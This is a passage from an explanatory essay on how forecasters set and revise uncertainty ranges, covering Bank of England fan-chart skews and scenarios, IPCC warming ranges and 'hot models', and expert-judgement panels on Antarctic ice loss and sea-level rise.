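One defence of skewing is that critics test how well it predicts the average outcome, when a committee might instead skew a range to draw attention to a danger. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld list several reasons for publishing a skew, some of which have little to do with prediction. The majority of a committee might use the skew to acknowledge a minority that disagrees with the central forecast. A central bank might also use it to hint that interest rates could change, without publishing a central forecast that would startle the markets.

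Other reasons on their list do imply a prediction. If oil prices jump after a committee has agreed its central forecast, skewing the range may be quicker than redoing the forecast. A committee may also have to assume for its central forecast that exchange rates or government policies won't change, even when it expects that they will. Exante Data's *The Bernanke Review* discusses such a case from 2022. Politicians had not yet agreed on a cap on energy prices, so the Bank's inflation forecast assumed that rising bills would hit households in full. The forecast turned out 2.7 percentage points too high. According to Exante Data, the committee could have used the skew more aggressively to allow for a cap that its chief economist later described as "anticipatable and anticipated". That would have meant skewing the range towards lower inflation.

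Readers of a fan chart can't tell which of these reasons explains a skew. If the skew reflects news about oil one quarter and a dissenting member the next, readers should react differently each time.

The defence of skewing is strongest for rare disasters, because even a justified warning will usually be followed by no disaster. If each of the Bank's 28 skewed two-year forecasts had correctly signalled that the chance of a severe shock had risen from 2% to 6%, and the forecasts were independent, there would still be an 18% chance that no shock followed any of them. Had the chance stayed at 2%, that figure would be 57%. A complete run of false alarms would therefore be only about three times as likely if the warnings were wrong as if they were right. In practice it would be even weaker evidence against them, because forecasts made in successive quarters cover much of the same period. Knüppel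 and Schultefrankenfeld's test shows that the skew was a poor guide to ordinary errors, but it can't show whether the Bank was right to worry about something much worse.

People who use a fan chart to make decisions need its probabilities to match what the committee publishing it believes. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on a measure that would prevent £10 billion of damage in a recession. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of a recession is above 10%. If the committee believes the chance is 6% but publishes 21% as a warning, the government will spend the money when it shouldn't. A government that is especially afraid of recessions can count the damage as £20 billion, which lowers the threshold to 5%, and it would then act on the committee's real estimate of 6%. If the published figure already includes the committee's caution, a government that also adds its own will count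 the same caution twice.

There is also little evidence that such warnings work. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld cite a 2002 study by Rasche and Thornton, which found that the US Federal Reserve's statements about the balance of risks were not a crucial influence on market expectations of interest rates. At the time, however, those statements probably reflected the Federal Reserve's priorities more than the shape of its forecast.

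### Scenarios in place of fans

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He recommended, among other things, that the Bank retire the fan chart, make more use of scenarios and put less emphasis on its central forecast (Aikman and Barwell, 2026, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*). Aikman and colleagues, in their comparison, quote his view that fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations".

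The Bank has gone a long way in that direction. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bank's April 2026 Monetary Policy Report contained no central projection. It gave three scenarios for how an energy shock could affect the British economy. In Scenario A, the shock is short-lived and has no further effects on wages and prices. In Scenario B, energy prices stay higher for longer, with modest further effects. In Scenario C, energy prices rise sharply and stay high, and the effects on wages and prices are much stronger.

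Scenarios suit catastrophic risks better than the two-piece normal does. A committee that fears a crisis but otherwise expects an ordinary year can't express that by skewing a bell curve, because the skew mostly adds probability to mildly bad outcomes. The table compares the two growth forecasts from the earlier example with a third, which gives 95% weight to the symmetric forecast and 5% to a crisis scenario. In the crisis, growth averages −4% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

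| Forecast | Chance of growth below 2% | Chance of growth below 0% | Chance of growth below −3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 50% | 6% | 0.004% |
| Skewed | 67% | 21% | 0.8% |
| Symmetric plus crisis scenario | 52% | 10% | 4.2% |

Skewing the forecast greatly raises the probability of a slightly disappointing year but still leaves the probability of a deep slump below 1%. Adding the crisis scenario instead gives a deep slump about five times the probability that the skew does, and hardly changes the probabilities for an ordinary year. A committee that used the skew to warn of a crisis would therefore get the probabilities for ordinary years wrong, and those years supply nearly all the data for a test.

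The third forecast needs a weight for the crisis, but the Bank's scenarios came without probabilities from a committee. Brignone and colleagues, who work at the Bank, later estimated weights by calculating which mixture of the three scenarios came closest to a survey of the inflation rates that British firms expected. Scenario B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, Scenario C about a third and Scenario A almost none. By their measure, the mixture covered 99% of the risks in the main part of the firms' distribution. Without Scenario C, it covered 87 to 89% and gave too little probability to high inflation.

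This method can reveal that a set of scenarios leaves out a danger that worries firms, but it can't show that the firms are right. Brignone and colleagues say that policymakers may view the overall risks differently and may weight the scenarios differently.

Some researchers still see value in the Bank's fan charts. In experiments with the public and experts, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, found that people understood fan charts well, and that the charts conveyed both the expected outcome and the uncertainty around it better than dot plots, plain ranges and other formats. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, would keep fan charts, with widths based on past forecast errors, and adjust them when surveys show unusual uncertainty. He accepts that a forecaster could in principle skew the fan, but argues that there is "no convincing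 way" to decide by how much. In a companion paper, *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Millard, 2026), he recommends scenarios for specific dangers and fan charts for general uncertainty.

Millard's arrangement would let a committee warn of a particular disaster without distorting its probabilities for everything else, but it would also make the warning harder to check. Researchers could test the Bank's skew because the committee published it as a number every quarter. If a future report describes a crisis without giving its probability, the description will be compatible with whatever happens, just as the Nankai panel's range is. A committee could avoid this by publishing its own weight for each scenario in advance, though it would take many decades to test the weights for a crisis that it expects once in fifty years.

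## Why did climate scientists widen one set of model ranges and narrow the next?

Climate scientists forecast conditions at the end of the century, so most of their ranges can't be scored for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, bases its forecasts on simulations from research groups around the world. In 2013 it decided that the models' range for warming by 2100 was too narrow, and in 2021 it decided that the range from a newer set of models was too wide. Both times, it compared the models with outside evidence about how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and it trusted that evidence more than the models' spread.

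Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. The transient climate response is how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises steadily by 1% a year. The transient response is smaller because the oceans are still absorbing heat at that point. The transient response is the main source of uncertainty about temperatures late this century, except when emissions are very low.

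### The same end points, a lower stated level

For its 2013 report, the IPCC took one simulation from each model and set a range extending 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average, which on a bell curve is a 90% interval. In a scenario with very high emissions, this gave warming of 2.6 to 4.8°C by 2081–2100, compared with 1986–2005. The IPCC kept these end points but called the range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%.

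One reason was that the set of models contained whatever simulations research groups had contributed, and nobody had designed it to cover all the uncertainty. The IPCC noted that varying the physics of a single older model thousands of ways produced a substantially wider range than the whole set of models at the time. The lower level also allowed for uncertainty about how strongly greenhouse gases and airborne particles heat or cool the planet.

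The most specific reason concerned the transient response. After weighing observations as well as models, the IPCC judged that this response was likely between 1 and 2.5°C, according to GreenFacts, a website that reproduces the report's summary. The models' own 5–95% range was about the same, so the IPCC was in effect treating their 90% range as a 66% range. If that was right for the response, it was also right for the models' range for the warming that the response causes.

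A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the average, and a 66% interval extends 0.954. If the end points stay the same, then

new standard deviation = old standard deviation × 1.645 / 0.954 = old standard deviation × 1.72

The table shows what this does to the forecast for very high emissions, which has an average of 3.7°C.

| | Read as a 90% interval | Relabelled as a 66% interval |
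|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.67°C | 1.15°C |
| 90% interval | 2.6 to 4.8°C | 1.8 to 5.6°C |
| Chance of more than 4.8°C | 5% | 17% |
| Chance of more than 6°C | 0.03% | 2.3% |

Relabelling makes warming of more than 6°C about eighty times as likely. But "likely" means *at least* 66%, so 1.72 is the largest multiplier the label allows. The IPCC also said its likely ranges "are not probabilistic", so a planner who needs the chance of exceeding 6°C has to guess both the exact probability of the range and the shape of the tail.

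The IPCC's previous report, from 2007, had instead used an uneven range, from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it, because a warmer planet may absorb less of the carbon dioxide that people emit. For an average of 3.7°C, this would give 2.2 to 5.9°C. The main simulations for the 2013 report used preset carbon dioxide concentrations, so they left out this feedback. The ranges for high emissions therefore narrowed, and the IPCC warned that they weren't comparable with the earlier ones. Someone worried about the worst case could easily have mistaken this change in what the ranges covered for scientific progress.

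### A forecast that is already half scored

The experts departed further from the models in the same report's forecast for 2016–2035. Surface warming had slowed from about 0.26°C per decade in 1984–1998 to about 0.04°C per decade in 1998–2012, and most simulations hadn't reproduced the slowdown. The IPCC attributed it in roughly equal parts to natural variability and to weaker heating, mainly because of changes in the sun and volcanoes. It also had evidence that some models were too sensitive. The table shows the main ranges it considered, all relative to 1986–2005.

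| Method | Warming in 2016–2035 |
|---|---|
| Raw models, 5–95% | 0.48 to 1.15°C |
| Models restarted from the temperatures observed in 2006–2012 | 0.36 to 0.79°C |
| The same, minus 10% for oversensitive models | 0.32 to 0.71°C |
| Observed temperature in 2012 plus the models' rates of warming | 0.29 to 0.69°C |
| Published range, "likely" | 0.3 to 0.7°C |

The published range is 40% narrower than the raw one, but it also has a lower stated probability of containing the outcome. If both ranges come from bell curves, the standard deviation is 0.20°C for the raw range and 0.21°C for the published one. The experts therefore hardly changed the uncertainty, but they moved the whole forecast down by about 0.3°C.

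Half of the forecast period is now over. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the average temperature for 2016–2025 at 1.26°C above 1850–1900. The forecast used 1986–2005 as its baseline, so the warming between 1850–1900 and 1986–2005 has to be subtracted. The IPCC estimated that warming at 0.61°C in 2013. It later raised the estimate by 0.08°C, to 0.69°C, because of better data and methods, according to *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of its 2021 report. Subtracting 0.69°C from 1.26°C gives 0.57°C, a little above the middle of the published range.

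The forecast is for the twenty-year average, and the second decade will probably be warmer than the first. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity is now warming the planet by 0.27°C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. The observed trend, which includes natural variability, is 0.30°C per decade.

| Warming per decade | Average for 2026–2035 | Average for 2016–2035 |
|---|---|---|
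| 0.20°C | 0.77°C | 0.67°C |
| 0.27°C | 0.84°C | 0.71°C |
| 0.30°C | 0.87°C | 0.72°C |
| 0.40°C | 0.97°C | 0.77°C |

At current rates, the outcome will land almost exactly on the upper end of the experts' range. It would be well inside the raw models' range and closer to the middle of that range (0.82°C) than to the middle of the experts' range (0.5°C). Since the two forecasts are about equally uncertain, the raw models' forecast would have given that outcome the higher probability. The experts' revision will have helped only if the second decade is less than about 0.18°C warmer than the first. A large volcanic eruption could keep the warming below that, but the forecast was made on the explicit assumption that there wouldn't be one.

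The comparison may even be slightly unfair to the raw models. Their range is for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea, which has risen a little less. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* puts the effect on the 2013 report's models at about 0.05°C in 2022. Still, this is only one outcome, and a 20-year average of 0.71°C would favour the raw forecast over the revised one by only about 1.4 to one.

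Whether the forecast looks accurate can depend on the baseline. The IPCC also stated its forecast relative to 1850–1900, by adding 0.61°C to both ends, which gave 0.91 to 1.31°C. The average is on course to be about 1.40°C on that baseline, well above the range. But most of this miss comes from the revised estimate of how much the planet had warmed before 1986–2005, which the experts weren't forecasting. They also judged an average more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level very unlikely. The average will probably stay below that threshold, because the second decade would have to be nearly half a degree warmer than the first to exceed it.

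Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist who contributed to the 2013 report, assessed the forecast in Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* (2023). He thought it was still reasonable but perhaps a little cautious, and that the lower end could have been 0.4°C instead of 0.3°C. The years from 2016 to 2022 had fallen in the middle and upper half of the range, and 2023 was going to be near the top. With two more years of data, the upper end looks more doubtful than the lower one.

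Hawkins also points out that the temperature records available in 2013 were too low. Some missed part of the warming because they didn't cover the whole planet, and some of the research showing this appeared too late for the report. Zeke Hausfather, another climate scientist, explains in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* that the gradual switch from ships to buoys for measuring sea temperatures introduced another error. These errors caused part of the gap between modelled and measured temperatures that had seemed to justify a lower forecast. Much of the rest came from natural variability that soon reversed.

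This looks like the overreaction to short records that psychologists see in the laboratory, although the experts had better reasons for it than most participants do. They had about fifteen years of data and two plausible explanations, and no good way to tell which was right. Either the models were too sensitive, which implied lower future warming, or the mismatch was due to chance, which didn't. They did allow that natural variability might add to the warming in the following years. In 2021 the IPCC raised its near-term forecast by 0.1 to 0.2°C and noted that this was the same size as the "ad-hoc" cut it had made in 2013.

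### Models that ran hot

The next generation of models had the opposite problem. In about a fifth of them, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the planet by more than 5°C, and more than a quarter were more sensitive than any model in the previous set. Climate scientists call these the "hot models". In the very-high-emissions scenario, the upper end of the models' 5–95% range was about 20% higher than in 2013. The IPCC attributes about half of the extra warming to higher sensitivity and the rest to stronger heating in scenarios that were supposed to be comparable.

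The old method weighted every model equally. Because 18% of models had a sensitivity above 5°C, it would in effect have given sensitivities that high a probability of 18%. Hausfather and his co-authors argue in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) that equal weighting had worked reasonably well before only because the spread of sensitivities happened to match other evidence. The models also aren't independent. Some share whole components, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, so equal weighting can count nearly the same model several times.

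Part of the evidence against the hot models was that the most sensitive ones did poorly at reproducing the temperatures of the last century and a half. Those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble reproducing that too. In a large 2020 review, Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: warming since the nineteenth century, climates of the distant past, and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. According to Carbon Brief, they put sensitivity at 2.6 to 4.1°C with 66% probability and at 2.2 to 4.9°C with 90% probability. The IPCC then adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, compared with 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013.

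As with the hydrologist's two forecasts, lines of evidence that agree justify a narrower range when their errors are independent. The evidence from ice ages, thermometers and cloud physics has fairly different weaknesses, so its errors are probably much closer to independent than the models' errors are. This is the main reason to think the IPCC was right to rely on that evidence over the spread of the models.

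### How the IPCC narrowed the range

The IPCC first corrected the models with three published methods, all of which use observed temperatures:

- Liang and colleagues gave more weight to models that reproduced past warming well and that weren't near-copies of others.
- Tokarska and colleagues used a pattern across the models, in which those that had warmed more in recent decades also warmed more in future. If the average model has warmed too much so far, the pattern shows how much to take off its forecast.
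- Ribes and colleagues started from the models' range and updated it statistically with the whole temperature record since 1850.

Each method produced a much narrower range than the raw models did. The IPCC averaged the three results percentile by percentile, as Bosse and colleagues did with their crowd's COVID-19 forecasts.

It then made a separate forecast with an emulator, a very simple model that treats the planet as two layers, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean. Its behaviour depends mainly on how much extra heat the planet sends back to space for each degree of warming (a), and how much the deep ocean takes up for each degree (k). Both follow from the two measures of sensitivity. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre, so

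a = 4 / equilibrium sensitivity

k = 4 / transient response − a

The IPCC's central estimates were 3°C for the equilibrium sensitivity and 1.8°C for the transient response, so *a* is about 1.33 and *k* is about 0.89. In the simplest version of the emulator, warming is the heating divided by (*a* + *k*), so heating of 6 watts per square metre would cause 2.7°C of warming. The same heating would cause 1.8°C of warming at the low ends of the IPCC's 90% ranges for the two measures, and 3.6°C at the high ends. Hot models affect this calculation only to the extent that they influenced the experts' judgement of sensitivity.

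Finally, the IPCC averaged the emulator's percentiles with those of the corrected models, giving each equal weight. This was cautious, because the resulting range is no narrower than the average width of the two ranges. All three correction methods use the same thermometer record, which also influenced the sensitivity estimates behind the emulator. Treating the results as independent would have counted that record several times and made the range much too narrow, as when the radiologists double counted an X-ray.

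The table compares the raw and revised forecasts for 2081–2100, in degrees above 1850–1900, with 5–95% ranges in brackets.

| Emissions | Raw models | IPCC's revised range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 (1.3 to 2.8) | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.4) |
| Intermediate | 2.9 (2.1 to 4.0) | 2.7 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| High | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.5) | 3.6 (2.8 to 4.6) |
| Very high | 4.8 (3.6 to 6.5) | 4.4 (3.3 to 5.7) |

Nearly all of the narrowing was at the top of the range. Carbon Brief calculates that the revised forecasts for 2100 are 0.2 to 0.7°C below the raw average, depending on the scenario, or 15 to 29% less warming from 2015–2020 onwards.

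The IPCC also reversed the earlier relabelling by calling the revised ranges "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%. It noted that they were generally similar to the ranges it had called only "likely" in 2013. In the intermediate scenario, the old rule would have labelled the raw range of 2.1 to 4.0°C as likely, leaving about a 17% chance of more than 4°C. Treating the same range as a 90% interval lowers that chance to 5%. The revised range lowers it further, to about 0.4% if the upper half follows a bell curve. For most other quantities, including rainfall, the IPCC had no comparable evidence and kept the old rule.

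### Record heat and the narrower range

The years 2023 to 2025 gave the 2021 report's narrowing an early test. All three were warmer than any year before 2023, and 2024 set the record at 1.51°C above the 1850–1900 average. Hausfather finds that the planet has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade since 2011. The hot models may have been right, because the observed trend over recent periods like this is above the 5–95% range of the 2013 report's models and slightly above the average of the newer models, including the hot ones.

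The newer models match observations less well over longer periods, having warmed on average about 23% faster than the planet since 1970. If researchers drop models whose transient response is outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C, the rest match the long-term trend much better, and the recent trend is still within their range. But the match since 1970 is weak support for the narrowing, because the IPCC had already used most of those decades of warming to decide which sensitivities were plausible, leaving only the years since about 2020 as new evidence.

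The fifteen-year trend probably overstates the underlying rate, because it begins in 2011 with a strong La Niña, a natural cooling of the Pacific, and ends soon after an El Niño, its warm counterpart. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15°C warmer than expected from human influence alone, but that 2025 was close to the expected level. They attribute the high rate of human-caused warming to record greenhouse gas emissions and a decline in the airborne particles that reflect sunlight. Neither cause implies that the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC thought. Hausfather thinks their estimate of 0.27°C per decade fits the screened models better than the full set, though he says that "the jury is still very much out".

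A more worrying sign is the energy imbalance, the difference between the heat that the planet receives and the heat that it loses. Forster and colleagues find that it rose from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025. They say that researchers are still investigating a rapid increase in 2023 and 2024. A larger imbalance means that more warming is on its way, and it can also mean that sensitivity is higher. The emulator's arithmetic shows why the second inference is uncertain:

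equilibrium sensitivity = 4 × warming so far / (heating − imbalance)

Suppose the planet has warmed by 1.25°C and the total heating is 3 watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues put the imbalance at 0.87 watts per square metre for 2006–2018 and 1.12 for 2013–2025. That increase raises the implied sensitivity from 2.3 to 2.7°C. But if reflective particles cancel more of the greenhouse effect than scientists think, so that the heating is only 2.5 watts, the implied sensitivity at the later imbalance is 3.6°C. Uncertainty about the particles can therefore matter more than the observed change in the imbalance. The formula also assumes that the planet's response to each degree stays the same as it warms, which may not be true.

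The IPCC's range for 2021–2040 will be a cleaner test. In the intermediate scenario, it is 1.2 to 1.8°C above 1850–1900, compared with 1.0 to 2.3°C for the raw models. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025. By the middle of the period, it would be about 1.52°C if it rose at 0.27°C per decade, or 1.59°C at 0.4°C per decade. Both values are well within both ranges, and the revised range is less than half as wide, so it would get the better interval score. On present evidence, narrowing the range improved this forecast. That doesn't mean the range for 2100 is also better, because a high climate sensitivity would mostly affect warming in later decades.

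Observed warming trends now exceed those in the models used in 2013 by more than they fell short during the slowdown. A panel that raised its forecasts today because of fifteen fast years would be reasoning the same way as its predecessor, which lowered them after fifteen slow ones. It might be right this time, since the energy imbalance supports faster warming and emissions are still high. But a short trend alone shouldn't change a forecast for 2100 very much.

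### Keeping the hot models for the tail

Even scientists who want to give the hot models less weight don't want to discard them. Hausfather and his co-authors think there is still more than a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C. They object to the number of hot models, which pulls up the average and makes extreme outcomes look too probable in studies of heatwaves, crops or disease. They recommend using screened models for likely outcomes and more sensitive models for unlikely but severe ones. The IPCC similarly judged warming above its revised range very unlikely but "not impossible", and assessed its consequences separately.

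This arrangement resembles the scenarios that replaced the Bank of England's fan charts, but the sensitivity estimates also give the bad scenario a rough probability, so a planner can weigh its damage by its likelihood. If warming above the revised range would cost ten times as much as the central forecast, a 5% chance of it would add about half the central forecast's cost to the expected cost. A study that screened out the hot models and reported only the remaining range would omit both the bad scenario and its probability.

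Researchers can also use every model by comparing them at the moment each one reaches a given level of warming, such as 3°C, rather than in the year 2100. A hot model reaches 3°C sooner, but it may still simulate rainfall or drought at that temperature as well as any other. Carbon Brief gives the example of drought in the south-western United States, where the models disagree for reasons that have little to do with sensitivity. Researchers then have to estimate separately when the planet will reach 3°C and how likely it is to do so.

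Hot models are useful for exploring only the dangers they simulate. They don't simulate a rapid collapse of ice sheets, which could raise sea level far above the IPCC's likely range, so no choice of weights for these models could have accounted for that risk.

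## How do expert panels revise a range when the models leave out a possible disaster?

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on bedrock far below sea level, which makes it prone to collapse. Losing all of the most vulnerable part would raise sea level by more than 3 metres, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025), a summary of seven years of British and American research. Ice-sheet models have represented such a collapse poorly or not at all. Experts can't find its probability by widening or reweighting the models' ranges, so panels have drawn their own.

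Ice shelves, the floating extensions of glaciers, hold back the ice behind them. If a shelf breaks up, the glacier flows faster and may retreat over bedrock that gets deeper inland, which speeds up the flow again. Scientists call this marine ice sheet instability. The break-up could also expose an ice cliff so tall that it crumbles under its own weight and exposes another tall cliff behind it. Nobody has observed this process, which is called marine ice cliff instability.

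A model's track record is little help in judging the risk of a disaster it leaves out. The IPCC's earlier sea-level forecasts matched what happened between 2007 and 2018, but they would have matched equally well whether or not an ice-sheet collapse was coming later in the century. Panel organisers therefore test the experts instead of the model. Because they can't find out who is right about a collapse, they use questions they can check to see whose 90% intervals usually contain the true value.

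### Cooke's method

Structured expert judgement most often follows a procedure that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the steps:

1. The organisers write about ten test questions from the experts' own field, with answers that the organisers know or soon will. An ice-sheet panel had to estimate how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10.
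2. For every quantity, in the test and in the real questions, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Some panels add the 25th and 75th.
3. An analyst scores each expert's test answers for statistical accuracy, which is a measure of calibration, and for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.
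5. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions for the real questions, using these weights.

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a calibrated expert, 5% of true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. To measure how far an expert's results depart from these shares, the analyst calculates

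departure = 2 × number of questions × sum over the bins of s × ln(s / p)

where s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have, and an empty bin adds nothing. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far by chance. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* approximates it with a standard chi-square distribution. The table applies the formula to five imaginary experts who each answered ten questions.

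| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

Expert D's "90%" intervals were too narrow and contained only four of the ten answers. Expert E's intervals contained all ten, but E scored worse than D because every answer was above E's median. Counting only the answers that fell inside the intervals would have tied E with B for first place.

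The test is so coarse that Expert C, whose intervals contained only six of the ten answers, would pass the usual cut-offs of 0.01 or 0.05 with a score of 0.10. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but says such differences are common. Of 530 experts in studies since 2006, only 140 scored above 0.05.

Expert B may have hit every time by giving very wide ranges, so experts are also scored on informativeness, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one that covers everybody's answers. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range. Suppose D's ranges are half as wide as B's, so that D scores 2 for informativeness and B scores 1. The products are 0.004 for D and 0.55 for B, so B would get more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off.

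Cooke wants accuracy to dominate like this, and he criticises scores that let narrow ranges make up for misses. His example uses an average of interval scores over all stated levels, which is close to the measure epidemiologists used for COVID-19 forecasts. Suppose the sea is equally likely to rise by any amount between 0 and 1 metre. One expert spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 metres, and another from 0.3 to 0.7 metres. The second expert rules out 60% of what could happen and the first only 30%, but on average they get the same score.

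The last step, combining the experts' judgments, matters most for disasters. When experts disagree, averaging their percentiles can produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert's 90% interval is 10 to 30 cm and another's is 90 to 110 cm, averaging the percentiles gives 50 to 70 cm. Averaging the probabilities, as Cooke does, gives about 12 to 108 cm if both experts' distributions are bell curves. Averaging probabilities also tends to give a better central estimate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of an equally weighted combination of distributions was 29% better than an average of the experts' medians, and that weighting experts by performance raised the improvement to 58%.

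### The ice-sheet panel of 2018

The best-known use of the method on ice sheets is by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They gathered 22 specialists, 13 in Washington and nine near London, for two-day workshops. Each specialist answered 16 test questions, then estimated how much snow would build up on Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, how much meltwater would run off, and how much ice would flow into the sea. They did this for four dates between 2050 and 2300, assuming that warming levels off in 2100 at either 2°C or 5°C. Fixing the temperature kept the answers from depending on anyone's view of climate sensitivity.

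The experts' statistical accuracy scores varied by a factor of more than a million. Bamber and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, so only eight experts received any weight, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one. A stricter cut-off would have given the combined forecast its best score but left only two experts. They chose the looser one so that both workshops would be represented, and it made the final ranges somewhat wider.

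They also asked the experts how the dangers were connected. For example, if melting in Greenland exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, what is the chance that the flow of ice into the sea exceeds its 95th percentile too? The chance is 5% if the two are independent, but it can be much higher if extreme heat drives both. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, the three ice sheets' separate 95th percentiles add up to 12.1 metres of sea-level rise. The 95th percentile of the total would be that high only if the three contributions always rose and fell together. It would be 8.2 metres if they were independent, and it was 9.7 metres with the connections the experts described.

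The table compares the panel's results for 2100 with the model-based range in the IPCC's 2013 report. All figures are for ice sheets alone.

| Forecast | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2013, very high emissions | 19 cm | 6 to 35 cm | Not given |
| Panel, 2°C | 26 cm | 12 to 53 cm | 81 cm |
| Panel, 5°C | 51 cm | 22 to 112 cm | 178 cm |

The panel's 5°C case is roughly comparable to the IPCC's very high emissions scenario. After adjusting for the remaining differences in temperature, Bamber and colleagues put the top of the panel's likely range at 94 cm, almost three times the IPCC's 35 cm. A reader who extended the IPCC's range with a bell curve would have put the 95th percentile at about 45 cm, which is below the panel's median.

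The panel's range is also skewed upward. In the 5°C case, the 95th percentile is 127 cm above the median, while the 5th percentile is only 44 cm below it. Bamber and colleagues then added mountain glaciers, the expansion of warming seawater and other sources, which gave a 90% interval of 62 to 238 cm for total sea-level rise. They concluded that coastal planners should consider a rise of more than 2 metres by 2100.

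In 2012, a smaller panel had answered similar questions for warming of 3.5°C, giving a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm. The closest comparable figures from the 2018 panel, halfway between its two cases, are a median of about 30 cm and a 95th percentile of about 120 cm. The questions weren't identical, but six years of research seem to have raised the upper tail while barely changing the central estimate. Bamber and colleagues call this negative learning and attribute it partly to new studies of ice cliffs. Central bankers' skews had a poor record, but they applied to quarterly forecasts of a well-measured quantity, and nobody has a comparable record for ice sheets.

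Checking the panel's estimates against actual sea-level rise will take a long time. Ice sheets lost about 390 billion tonnes a year between 2010 and 2019, enough to raise the sea by 1.1 mm a year. At that constant rate, they would add about 5 cm between 2000 and 2050, which is at the bottom of the panel's likely range for 2050 in the 2°C case (5 to 18 cm). The loss has been accelerating, so the actual contribution will probably be higher. But even an accurate forecast for 2050 would be weak evidence about the chance of 178 cm by 2100.

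### How the IPCC used the panel

The IPCC's 2021 report kept the panel's numbers separate from its main forecast. In the chapter *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues based the likely range only on processes they thought models could project with at least medium confidence. They published a second, "low confidence" range beside it. The table shows how they built this second range for total sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, under very high emissions.

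| Treatment of ice sheets | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes only | 0.77 m | 0.63 to 1.01 m |
| A model that includes ice-cliff collapse | 0.99 m | 0.82 to 1.19 m |
| The 2018 expert panel | 1.00 m | 0.70 to 1.60 m |
| Published low-confidence range | 0.88 m | 0.63 to 1.60 m |

The low-confidence range runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, so its top comes from the expert panel. The range's 95th percentile is 2.3 metres. For a city building a wall to withstand a 1-metre rise, the main range implies a chance of roughly one in six that the sea will rise higher, and the panel's range implies about one in two.

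Fox-Kemper and colleagues had low confidence in the panel because its members may have included processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and because nobody had examined their reasoning in detail. The first reason is odd, since the panel's purpose was to cover what the models left out. The second is fairer, because although the experts described which processes they thought most important, readers can't tell from a percentile how much of it comes from ice cliffs, so they can't easily correct it when the evidence on ice cliffs changes.

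The report also described a storyline for a very large rise, in which Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than expected, both kinds of instability begin, and Greenland melts faster than the models predict. Together these could add more than a metre by 2100. Fox-Kemper and colleagues gave the storyline no probability, and they declined to give a "very likely" range for sea level at all, although the same report gave one for temperature. They did say that the sea will eventually rise by more than 1.01 metres and that only the timing is uncertain. The IPCC's summary, as quoted in RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, says that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out".

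A planner can't weigh costs against a danger when told only that it "cannot be ruled out". Horton and Grandey have since developed a way to combine the models' projections with the experts' into one probability distribution, which does provide a very likely range. To use it, somebody has to decide how much to trust each source.

### Ice cliffs since the panel met

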